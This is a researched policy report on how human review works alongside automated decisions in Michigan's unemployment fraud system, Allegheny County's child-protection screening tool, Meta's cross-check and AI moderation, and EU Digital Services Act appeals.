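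It is also uncertain which cases a person really decided. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. In Kristen Mendyk's case, another of the five, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the District Court noted that the decisions were marked "batch" in the log, the label for an automatic step, and that MiDAS had completed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

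Whatever explains the gap, the agency overturned almost 10,000 findings that had passed through an investigator's hands. A person's involvement evidently guaranteed very little.

### What staff had to decide

When staff made fraud findings themselves, they used the same logic trees as the computer. If the claimant had not returned the questionnaire, the rules required them to find fraud.

Staff names appear beside almost every step in Michelle Davison's case file. The agency sent the questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. In December 2014 she phoned and gave her new address. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 the agency issued another fraud finding. She learned of it when the government seized her tax refund, and she won her appeal in May 2017.

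FAST and CSG argued in their defence that human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases, so automation could not have injured those people. The judge rejected this, partly because the rules had compelled the outcome whether a person or the computer applied them. The examiners' involvement was a fairly pure case of nominal review, and it nearly protected the companies that built and managed the system from liability.

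The reasons for the reversals also suggest that the rules caused more errors than careless checking did. In the batch that the agency reported in May 2017, 72% of the overturned findings rested on averaged wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who followed the agency's policy would have made the same errors. Without these cases, the agency would have overturned about 1,900 of 9,500 findings, or 20%. Better checking could have prevented many of the remaining errors. In 15% of all reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in another 7.5%, the information had reached the file after the original decision but nobody had acted on it.

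Some employees hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh for claimants, and CSG urged the agency to change this culture. It also proposed that the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who agreed could proceed, but one who disagreed would need a manager's approval, which would have made every override more work than agreement. The agency did not keep even this check. Its call for bids, quoted in a later District Court ruling, required software that could decide all types of issue "without staff intervention". Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, so human review was formally required throughout.

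Many employees handled a case after the fraud finding, but they had no authority to reconsider the finding. The head of the collections unit could not stop a collection. When people phoned her staff to dispute the accusation, the staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers. The staff who prepared files for bankruptcy cases had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

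Objections from inside the agency had mixed success. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency did not follow his advice. In August 2015 the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic decisions after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She still disputed the Department of Labor's view that federal rules barred an automated system from making such findings.

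### Who gained from the penalties

Interest and penalties from fraud findings went into a state fund. It grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The fund also held money from people who had committed fraud, so its growth does not show how much the state gained from false accusations.

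The penalty gave the state a strong financial interest in whether claimants had intended to commit fraud. If the agency had treated Cahoo's overpayment as a mistake, she would have owed at most $7,095. The fraud finding multiplied the demand by five. A careful check could therefore reduce the state's income, as under the Dutch recovery target, as well as take up staff time, as in the cost example at the start. Even if the claimant had been overpaid, the state would lose the penalty if the reviewer concluded that she had made an honest mistake.

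The state did not always collect, and the agency owed refunds in only 13% of the overturned findings with staff involvement that it reported in May 2017. By then it had paid out $722,093, or roughly $800 per case. The finished review led to refunds of $20.8 million. The money came partly from the penalty fund, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

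### Settlements and the evidence on accuracy

In early 2017 the agency settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit brought by claimants, the United Auto Workers union and a legal charity. Trained staff had been reviewing every potential fraud case since August 2015, and the settlement made that practice permanent. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer.

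Other terms of the settlement probably mattered more than the reviewer's presence. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) explains that employers' wage records would have to show which week the wages belonged to. Claimants would receive fraud findings by post as well as email, and the agency would not collect money while an appeal was pending. These changes gave the reviewer better evidence and the claimant a chance to object before losing money.

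Compensation took much longer. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. Three months later, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared it, although the agency had overturned nearly 44,000 findings. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two remaining supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

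There is little evidence on whether human review made new fraud findings more accurate. From 2020 to late 2022 the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, according to an audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. The closure rate does not measure how often staff were right. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still received calls every day about problems similar to the earlier ones. One person interviewed said that the agency had cleared her of fraud and then took nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a debt she disputed. Such accounts cannot establish an error rate, which would require someone outside the agency to re-examine a random sample of findings from before and after August 2015.

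Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with averages. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year before comparing it with the earnings she had reported. Officials had previously looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for details, but the scheme left recipients largely responsible for proving the figures wrong. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and named the removal of the human element at its outset as a key factor in the harm. Judging by the Michigan figures, bringing back human review would probably not have been enough if the official had to accept the averages. She would also have needed the authority to ask an employer when the person had worked, and to drop the debt if nobody could tell her.

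### AI checks on food assistance

Michigan now uses AI to look for errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal programme that helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) uses AI and fixed rules to check cases before staff approve them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA made 17,500 checks in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is less than $9 per check. Eligibility specialists, the state employees who handle applications, remain responsible for every decision. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

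Other states are making similar purchases. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that scores potential errors by risk so that caseworkers can start with the most likely ones. The state says the software has not led to wrongful refusals or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

States have a financial reason to hurry. Under a new federal law, most states that get at least 6% of SNAP payments wrong will eventually have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits. Michigan's error rate was 9.89% in the 2025 fiscal year, and the law could cost the state $300 million, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026).

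This incentive is less one-sided than Michigan's fraud penalties, because the error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments. A specialist who notices that a family is due more money helps both the family and the state. But eligible people whom the state wrongly refuses are counted in a separate measure. If a specialist is unsure about a flagged application, approving it may therefore raise the error rate that costs the state money, while refusing it cannot.

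## Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County who overruled the score

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score for each family, and they often overrule it. Green, who argues that overrides usually do harm, mentions these staff as an exception. The county has let outside researchers study its records, including those from a period when a technical fault put wrong scores on the screen.

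### From a phone call to an investigation

1. A teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour reports a concern about a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, whatever the score. The county has discretion over most other reports, which mainly concern neglect.

2. A screener gathers details from the caller, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. The records cover such things as earlier reports, arrests and mental health treatment.

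3. The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on the same records. It estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The screen shows a score from 1 to 20. If there are several children, it shows the highest score among them.

4. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory. The supervisor can still override the label but has to document the reason.

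5. If the supervisor orders an investigation, a different caseworker visits the family without seeing the score. She may open a case, which can lead to services, monitoring or, in severe cases, removal of the child.

The tool does risk selection, like Rotterdam's model, but the human check comes earlier, so Allegheny's staff can stop an investigation before it starts.

### What staff did when the score was wrong

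During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries returned zeros by mistake, so the tool could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The county later recalculated the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. The study excluded reports that the county had to investigate and families who already had an open investigation. That left 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, with 27,575 entries for individual children.

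| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11–15, when the score was correct or too high | around 30% |

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Families who should have had the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' decisions support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

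Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They still sent investigators to more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. The 66% includes these mistakes, so staff must have followed correct labels slightly more often than that. Below the top scores, they hardly distinguished inflated scores from correct ones. Some of these investigations may have been reasonable anyway, since a family wrongly scored 18 could have had a correct score of 17.

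"Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. The study therefore shows that people can catch a data fault when they can see the right data, but not how well they recognise a correctly calculated score that is too high or too low for a family.

### The gap between Black and white children

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*.

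| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

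The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the tool's gap is hypothetical, and its size depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps, though in the original analysis the staff's gap was smaller at every cut-off from 10 to 20. With the corrected data, using the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more children of both races than staff decisions did, which widens the gap. But the relative difference was also smaller under staff decisions. Staff selected Black children 16% more often than white children, while the tool would have selected them 36% more often.

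The last row of the table shows that the gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced, so staff may have reduced the disparity in the tool's recommendations largely by making decisions as they had before.

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most of them thought the tool gave too high a score to families who had a lot of contact with public services. The county has a record of a poor parent's therapy at a public clinic, but not of the private therapy a richer parent pays for. One caseworker wanted to drop a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. In a blog post about the study, the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who ignored a prison sentence from ten years earlier because they considered it irrelevant to the family's present situation.

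Five caseworkers said they took into account that people report Black families too readily. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Staff also overruled scores they thought were too low. One caseworker recommended investigating a mother with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and untreated dental problems.

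These interviews took place three years or more after the decisions in the data, and people may find reasons for a decision after making it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones, but they rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. They may have been right, but a caseworker can use the same explanation to dismiss any score, including a correct one.

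### Why these reviewers could correct the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the staff's working conditions, so their explanations are informed guesses. They emphasise that staff had the call and the original records as well as the score. When the software counted a family's history as zero, a screener could still look up the history, and she also knew the allegation, which the tool did not use. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the tool would leave out the allegation even if a father had killed the mother in front of the children.

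The staff had learned to screen calls without a score. They asked whether there was food in the fridge or whether the child was often alone at home, and they made a recommendation before they ran the tool. Making the recommendation first worked better in the experiments Green cites. If they were unsure, they asked colleagues at neighbouring desks. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that staff had time to inspect the records, although other researchers note that screeners may not have time to review everything in detail.

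Supervisors could override the score, and they declined to investigate about a third of the reports with a mandatory label. Caseworkers could only make recommendations, and one complained of having "very limited power."

The county's finances probably also helped, though these studies did not test this. Michigan's penalties and the Dutch savings target gave those agencies a reason to find people guilty. Allegheny County collects no penalty from a neglectful parent, and it saves the staff time of an investigation when a supervisor drops a weak report.

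### The child, the parents and the county

The county has a strong reason to avoid dismissing a report that should be investigated. Its human services director, Erin Dalton, told the Pennsylvania broadcaster WITF (2021) that reviews of serious cases often find an earlier call that staff had decided not to investigate. According to the NCJA, an American criminal justice association, she also said that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

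Parents want to avoid a needless investigation, which can be frightening and may end with the loss of their child. An investigation may rescue a child from danger or bring the family help, but it may also traumatise a safe child. A law that let reviewers override software only in the affected person's favour might suit decisions about benefits, but it would not work here, because dropping a report favours the parents and may leave the child in danger.

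Before the tool was introduced, screeners normally learned how a case turned out only if a child had died or nearly died. They could learn from a danger they had missed, but hardly ever from an investigation that had upset a family needlessly. This may be one reason they caught scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high.

An override may not reduce the number of investigations. The county investigated about 45% of the reports in De-Arteaga and colleagues' sample both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. If a supervisor drops one family's report, an investigator has time for another family's.

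A smaller racial gap may also mean more intervention. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes a narrower gap in opened cases to an increase in cases involving white children. This could help white children in danger, but not Black families under needless investigation. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that the county investigated more of the children with the highest scores after it introduced a new version of the tool. But the share of investigated children for whom it opened a case fell by 8 percentage points, perhaps partly because of other policy changes. Parents may see this as more intrusion with fewer results, while the county may see it as caution.

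Parents have no part in the screening decision. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool had no mechanism for amending past data, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation. A parent cannot have an old record corrected, although a screener may disregard it. A lawyer for one couple, the Hackneys, complained to the US Department of Justice of disability discrimination, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* She filed or helped with similar complaints for two other families, involving mental health conditions and addiction.

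### How much of the benefit came from discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared the tool alone with staff who used it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared staff who used the tool with staff who had no tool, based on almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

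The gap fell most, by 6 points, among cases with the highest scores, where staff had the least discretion because investigation is usually the default and a supervisor must approve any exception. The overall gap widened again over time, but the improvement among the highest-scoring cases lasted.

Both studies can be right, because staff and the tool may each improve on the other. But they point to different policies, since Cheng and colleagues warn that the mandatory label could discourage useful disagreement, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit it with much of the progress. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract with the county and still work with it, which they disclose. The county also introduced the tool everywhere at once, so a comparison over time cannot fully separate its effect from other changes.

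Grimon and Mills avoid that problem in *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a randomised experiment at another agency. They found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that fewer children went to hospital with injuries. The score there was purely informational, so a default may not be necessary. But only 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, compared with about half of those in Allegheny County's reports.

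A smaller racial gap does not prove that decisions are more accurate. A county that chose which families to investigate by tossing a coin would have no racial gap but would protect very few children. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or a new report came in within two months. They first found that the tool alone was more accurate than staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was better.

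Removal is also an odd standard, because it can happen only if the agency gets involved. Several staff members thought removal was a poor indicator of abuse or neglect and looked for immediate dangers instead.

Rittenhouse and colleagues measured errors differently, by counting children who entered foster care within six months after the county left them at home without an investigation. Such cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became rarer for both groups. Among the highest scores, however, more investigations ended without foster care. The researchers argue that these families may still have received useful help, but the study had no direct measure of how much an investigation burdens a family.

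### Staff discretion as a defence of the tool

The county has publicly defended the tool by pointing to its staff's independence. Green quotes the county's claim that the tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their own discretion. The claim serves to legitimize the tool, but it has some support, since reviewers in the study of wrong scores did catch errors.

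The defence covers errors in individual scores, but not the concerns of parents who object to the county's use of their health records or who cannot correct those records. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that racial disparity fell most where the tool limited discretion.

It also depends on staff continuing to catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners who started after the tool arrived would be as good at spotting its mistakes. Ten years on, many of the county's screeners may never have handled a call without it. The studies of wrong scores and of the tool's disparities cover its first version. In November 2018 the county stopped using public benefits as a predictor and dropped a second model, which had predicted whether someone would report the family again. The department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as designed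 "to support, not replace, professional judgment."

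## Meta's extra review for prominent users

Content moderators, who check posts on social media, work on a far larger scale than Allegheny County's screeners. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to act against posts about 100 million times a day, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* of December 2022. The Board points out that even if Meta were right 99% of the time, it would make a million mistakes a day. The Board is a panel that Meta funds to review its moderation, though its policy advice does not bind the company.

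These mistakes hurt two groups of people. If Meta removes a harmless post (a false positive), the poster loses her audience and perhaps some customers. If Meta leaves up a threat or a stolen intimate photo (a false negative), the target of the post suffers. The target is also an affected person, although Meta's decision is formally about somebody else's post.

### What a moderator has to work with

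Meta uses software and user reports to identify posts that may break its rules. If software or a moderator finds that a post does break them, Meta normally deletes it or covers it with a warning screen. Meta has long paid outside companies such as Accenture to supply moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

People could not check everything. At 30 seconds per post, 100 million checks a day would take more than 100,000 people, each working eight hours without a break. A moderator working at that speed would review 960 posts in a shift. If the company set her an accuracy target of 98%, she could meet it and still get 19 posts wrong. Accuracy here would mean agreement with the company's rules, so leaving up a harmless post that a badly written rule forbids would count as a mistake. A single target would also count wrongly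 deleting a holiday photo and missing a death threat as equal mistakes.

Most moderators cannot apply all of Meta's rules either. Meta reserves some for specialised teams because applying them requires context. Only those teams can make an exception for a post that is newsworthy, or that breaks the letter of a rule but not its purpose, even if an ordinary moderator sees that the exception fits. At the time of the Board's inquiry, about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for action reached these specialists through cross-check, its programme of extra review.

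### Up to five reviews before removal

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* exposed how cross-check favoured prominent users, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the newspaper's account of a confidential 2019 review, which found widespread favouritism that was "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Board for advice.

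When software or a moderator found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it. If the user was on one of Meta's lists, the post stayed up and went through further steps:

1. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country checked it.
2. If the regional team also found a violation, the post went to the Early Response Team, the first reviewers who could order its removal. They could apply every rule and exception.
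3. In difficult or risky cases, the Early Response Team consulted policy, legal and communications staff.
4. On rare occasions, senior executives decided.

A post could get up to five reviews, counting the original finding. If reviewers cleared it at any step, the process ended and the post stayed up.

On average, Meta took more than five days to decide on a listed user's post. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. Meta said the longest delays were for posts it had rated less harmful. But it also told the Board that posts get most of their views when they are new, so a harmful post removed after five days has probably already done most of its damage.

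Reviews of serious violations could be delayed too. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The video stayed online for more than a day, and an internal review found that it had 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told the Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook.

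### Who got on the lists

Meta had clear ways to find the people it did business with or depended on. A dedicated team made sure that government officials and bodies were on the lists. One criterion for companies, media organisations and creators was how much they spent on Meta's services or earned for Meta. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it removed a post by mistake. A case likely to reach the chief executive counted as "extremely high severity".

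Meta told the Board that cross-check protected journalists in war zones and people who shared hateful posts to condemn them. But Meta had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to list, and left the choice to individual employees who knew the local market.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of the accounts on the lists and 42% of the posts reviewed through them. Meta's revenue per user there was about three times as high as in Europe and 12 times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region. The Board concluded that cross-check seemed "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights. The Board could not check the individual names because Meta refused to share them, citing privacy law.

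### Why ordinary users waited behind celebrities

From 2021, ordinary users' posts could also get an extra review before removal. An algorithm picked out posts that Meta might have flagged by mistake, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the topic and how many people were likely to see the post. These posts went to the same regional teams, but the teams had to review listed users' posts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta removed it without the extra review.

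Many of those removals were probably wrong. Reviewers cleared about 80% of the posts they reached in this queue in February 2022 and about 70% that spring. The rate for unreviewed posts may have been lower if reviewers started with the strongest cases. Reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of listed users' posts, depending on the period, so at times Meta could have corrected more mistakes by moving reviewers from listed users to everyone else.

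A company that cares about its own losses has a reason to keep its reviewers on prominent users' posts, just as the hypothetical benefits agency had a reason to skip careful checks. Suppose that removing a famous musician's harmless post costs the company $1,000 in lost business and executives' time, and removing a teacher's costs it 10 cents. If the flag on the musician's post has a 30% chance of being wrong and the flag on the teacher's has an 80% chance, checking the musician's post is worth $300 to the company and checking the teacher's is worth 8 cents. The company would therefore assign a reviewer to the musician's post first, even if the teacher needs hers to find a missing pupil.

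The benefits agency gave nobody a careful check, while Meta provided very thorough review to people who could make its mistakes expensive.

### The same review helps posters and hurts targets

Extra review protected listed users partly because several reviewers had to agree to remove a post, so any one of them could keep it up. Suppose 1,000 posts by listed users are flagged, of which 600 are harmless and 400 break the rules. Two teams check every post, each team judges 90% of posts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If Meta removes a post only when both teams find a violation, it removes 1% of the harmless posts (0.1 × 0.1) and 81% of the posts that break the rules (0.9 × 0.9).

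| Outcome for 1,000 flagged posts | Meta removes all at once | Two teams check first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 600 | 6 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed immediately | 400 | 0 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed after a wait | 0 | 324 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up for good | 0 | 76 |

The extra checks save 594 harmless posts from removal, which greatly benefits the posters and their followers. The targets of the other 400 posts are all worse off, because each post stays up for days or permanently.

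Meta judged the programme by its "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared. In the example, the rate is 67%, but it includes the 76 posts that the teams cleared by mistake. A more lenient team would have a higher rate and do more harm. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether decisions under cross-check were more accurate than its ordinary decisions.

Meta told the Board that, for posts in the programme, it generally considered wrongful removals a bigger problem than views of harmful content, because of the "perception of censorship". For moderation as a whole, its main public measure was prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A company can lower prevalence by letting software remove more posts, and the measure does not count the harmless posts removed. Concern for its own reputation therefore gave Meta a reason to leave a celebrity's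 post up and to take an ordinary user's post down.

Hiding suspect posts until they are reviewed would protect targets, but it would silence a journalist with an accurate report for days. Hiring enough reviewers to decide within hours would help both groups, at Meta's expense. The Board noted that Meta had chosen not to provide enough reviewers for everyone.

### What Meta agreed to change

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would assess one, and refused five.

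| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Keep business considerations out of reviews of posts that matter for human rights | In part |
| Hide or remove potentially severe violations while they wait for review | In full; it said it already removed the most extreme ones |
| Stop running the programme with a backlog | In full |
| Stop giving listed users automatic priority over posts that the algorithm selects | In part |
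| Let users apply for a place on the lists | Refused |
| Publicly mark listed politicians, businesses and media accounts | Refused |
| Publish how many views harmful posts gained while they waited | Refused |

Meta answered "in part" on business considerations because it said they would "always be inherent" to its operations. It said that it had safeguards against bias and that no single team's interests determined a decision. It also said it would try to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons, which would at least make it possible to see which group was getting the reviewers.

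Meta refused to let users apply for cross-check because people might manipulate the process, and refused to mark accounts because attackers might target them. A human rights defender might well prefer to keep her place on a list private. But these reasons do not explain why Meta refused to publish the total views of harmful posts, which would have shown how much the programme harmed the people those posts targeted and need not have identified anyone. Meta said that it already reported prevalence and would work on an annual report about cross-check, but it did not commit to particular figures.

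Meta published a description of cross-check on the day the Board's opinion appeared. It had agreed only in part to work with civil society groups on whom to list, and its status report for the second half of 2024 marks that work as complete. The label is Meta's own and means that it finished what it had promised, which could be less than the Board had asked for.

### Fewer moderators since 2025

In January 2025 Meta relaxed some of its rules for ordinary users as well and focused its automated searches on illegal and severe content, partly to reduce wrongful removals. People who post stood to benefit, but there was some harm to the people targeted by posts. TechRound reports from Meta's figures for early 2025 that bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of viewed content on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, roughly one more view in every 10,000. Violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%. Meta attributed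 part of that rise to adjusting its filters to remove fewer posts by mistake.

The company was also handing more work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In spring 2025 Meta said these models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 the company announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

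By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta aimed for them to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The *Financial Times* also reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes, and points to tests in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

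In one of the tests Meta described in March, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If those results hold in daily use, ordinary posters and the people targeted by harmful posts both benefit. A model can also give every flagged post a second look at little cost, which Meta never did with human reviewers.

But the average error rate can fall while some users face more errors. Suppose human moderators make 800 mistakes on posts in English and 200 on posts in other languages. If AI makes 600 and 270, the total falls by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, while mistakes in other languages rise by 35%. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Employees told the *Guardian* in November that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found wrongful removals harder to reverse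 than before (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Neither the employees' accounts nor Meta's average includes error rates by language, which are needed to tell whether the two conflict.

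### Account bans and paid support

People whose accounts are banned can lose a business or years of photographs, so the remaining human reviewers matter most in these cases. In July 2026 the *New York Times* documented bans on an English-teaching page with almost a million followers and on JuneteenthNY, a project with more than 500,000. Meta did not identify the offending posts and rejected the appeals, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. A large following evidently did not guarantee a careful review. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that in June the Board had already raised "due process concerns" about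 bans.

Meta also sells better access to support. It promises round-the-clock help to subscribers to Meta Verified. *Hostage economy* (Ikram, 2026) calls the subscription a "paid sanctuary" in a first-person account of a suspension. Charging for access to a person would let the company earn money from ordinary users' complaints and leave people who cannot pay waiting longest. Reports disagree about whether subscribers get what Meta promises. The Board criticised the subscription for giving banned users no effective way to recover their accounts.

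One woman lost Facebook and Instagram accounts that held 20 years of photographs and messages. She paid for faster service but still reached only chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Meta заблокувала жінці Facebook та Instagram із 20 роками цифрових спогадів* (2026). Meta rejected her appeal within minutes and told her she could not appeal again. A person could have read her file in that time, but she had no way to find out whether anyone had.

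## Appeals to reviewers outside the platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024, lets users in the EU appeal to a reviewer whom the platform neither chose nor employs. Users can start this review themselves, whereas Meta decided whose posts got a second review under cross-check. The reviewer still depends on the platform, which often holds the evidence and does not have to follow the ruling.

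### From a removed post to an outside reviewer

1. The platform gives the user a statement of reasons. Under Article 17, it must tell her which rule or law it thinks she broke, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated means and how she can contest the decision.

2. She complains to the platform. Article 20 gives her at least six months to do this, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the targets of posts have the same right as the people who write them. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

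3. She takes the dispute to a certified body outside the company. Article 21 lets her choose any certified body that handles her kind of dispute. The body should normally decide within 90 days.

4. She can go to court at any stage.

As with the GDPR's right to human intervention, the organisation whose decision is in dispute supplies the human, and the word "solely" may allow it to provide only a nominal review. A user can also hardly argue against reasons she never properly received. People who complained to the German regulator in 2025 mainly criticised poor explanations for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

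### Who pays for the outside review

National regulators certify the dispute bodies. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists financial independence from both platforms and users among the conditions for certification. The law allows a body to charge the user a small fee. If the user wins, she gets this fee back and the platform must pay the body's fees.

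In practice, the user pays nothing, and the platform pays regardless of who wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, attribute this to competition, since users choose among eleven dispute bodies and one that charged them would lose them to the others. Hungary's body dropped its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026.

The arrangement differs from the one Fiala and Husovec tested in 2018 and 2019, before the law existed. They simulated content moderation in a laboratory game and found that an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. In the game, the person complaining paid a noticeable fee and got it back only if she won. The platform paid for the process only if it lost, and it had to obey the result.

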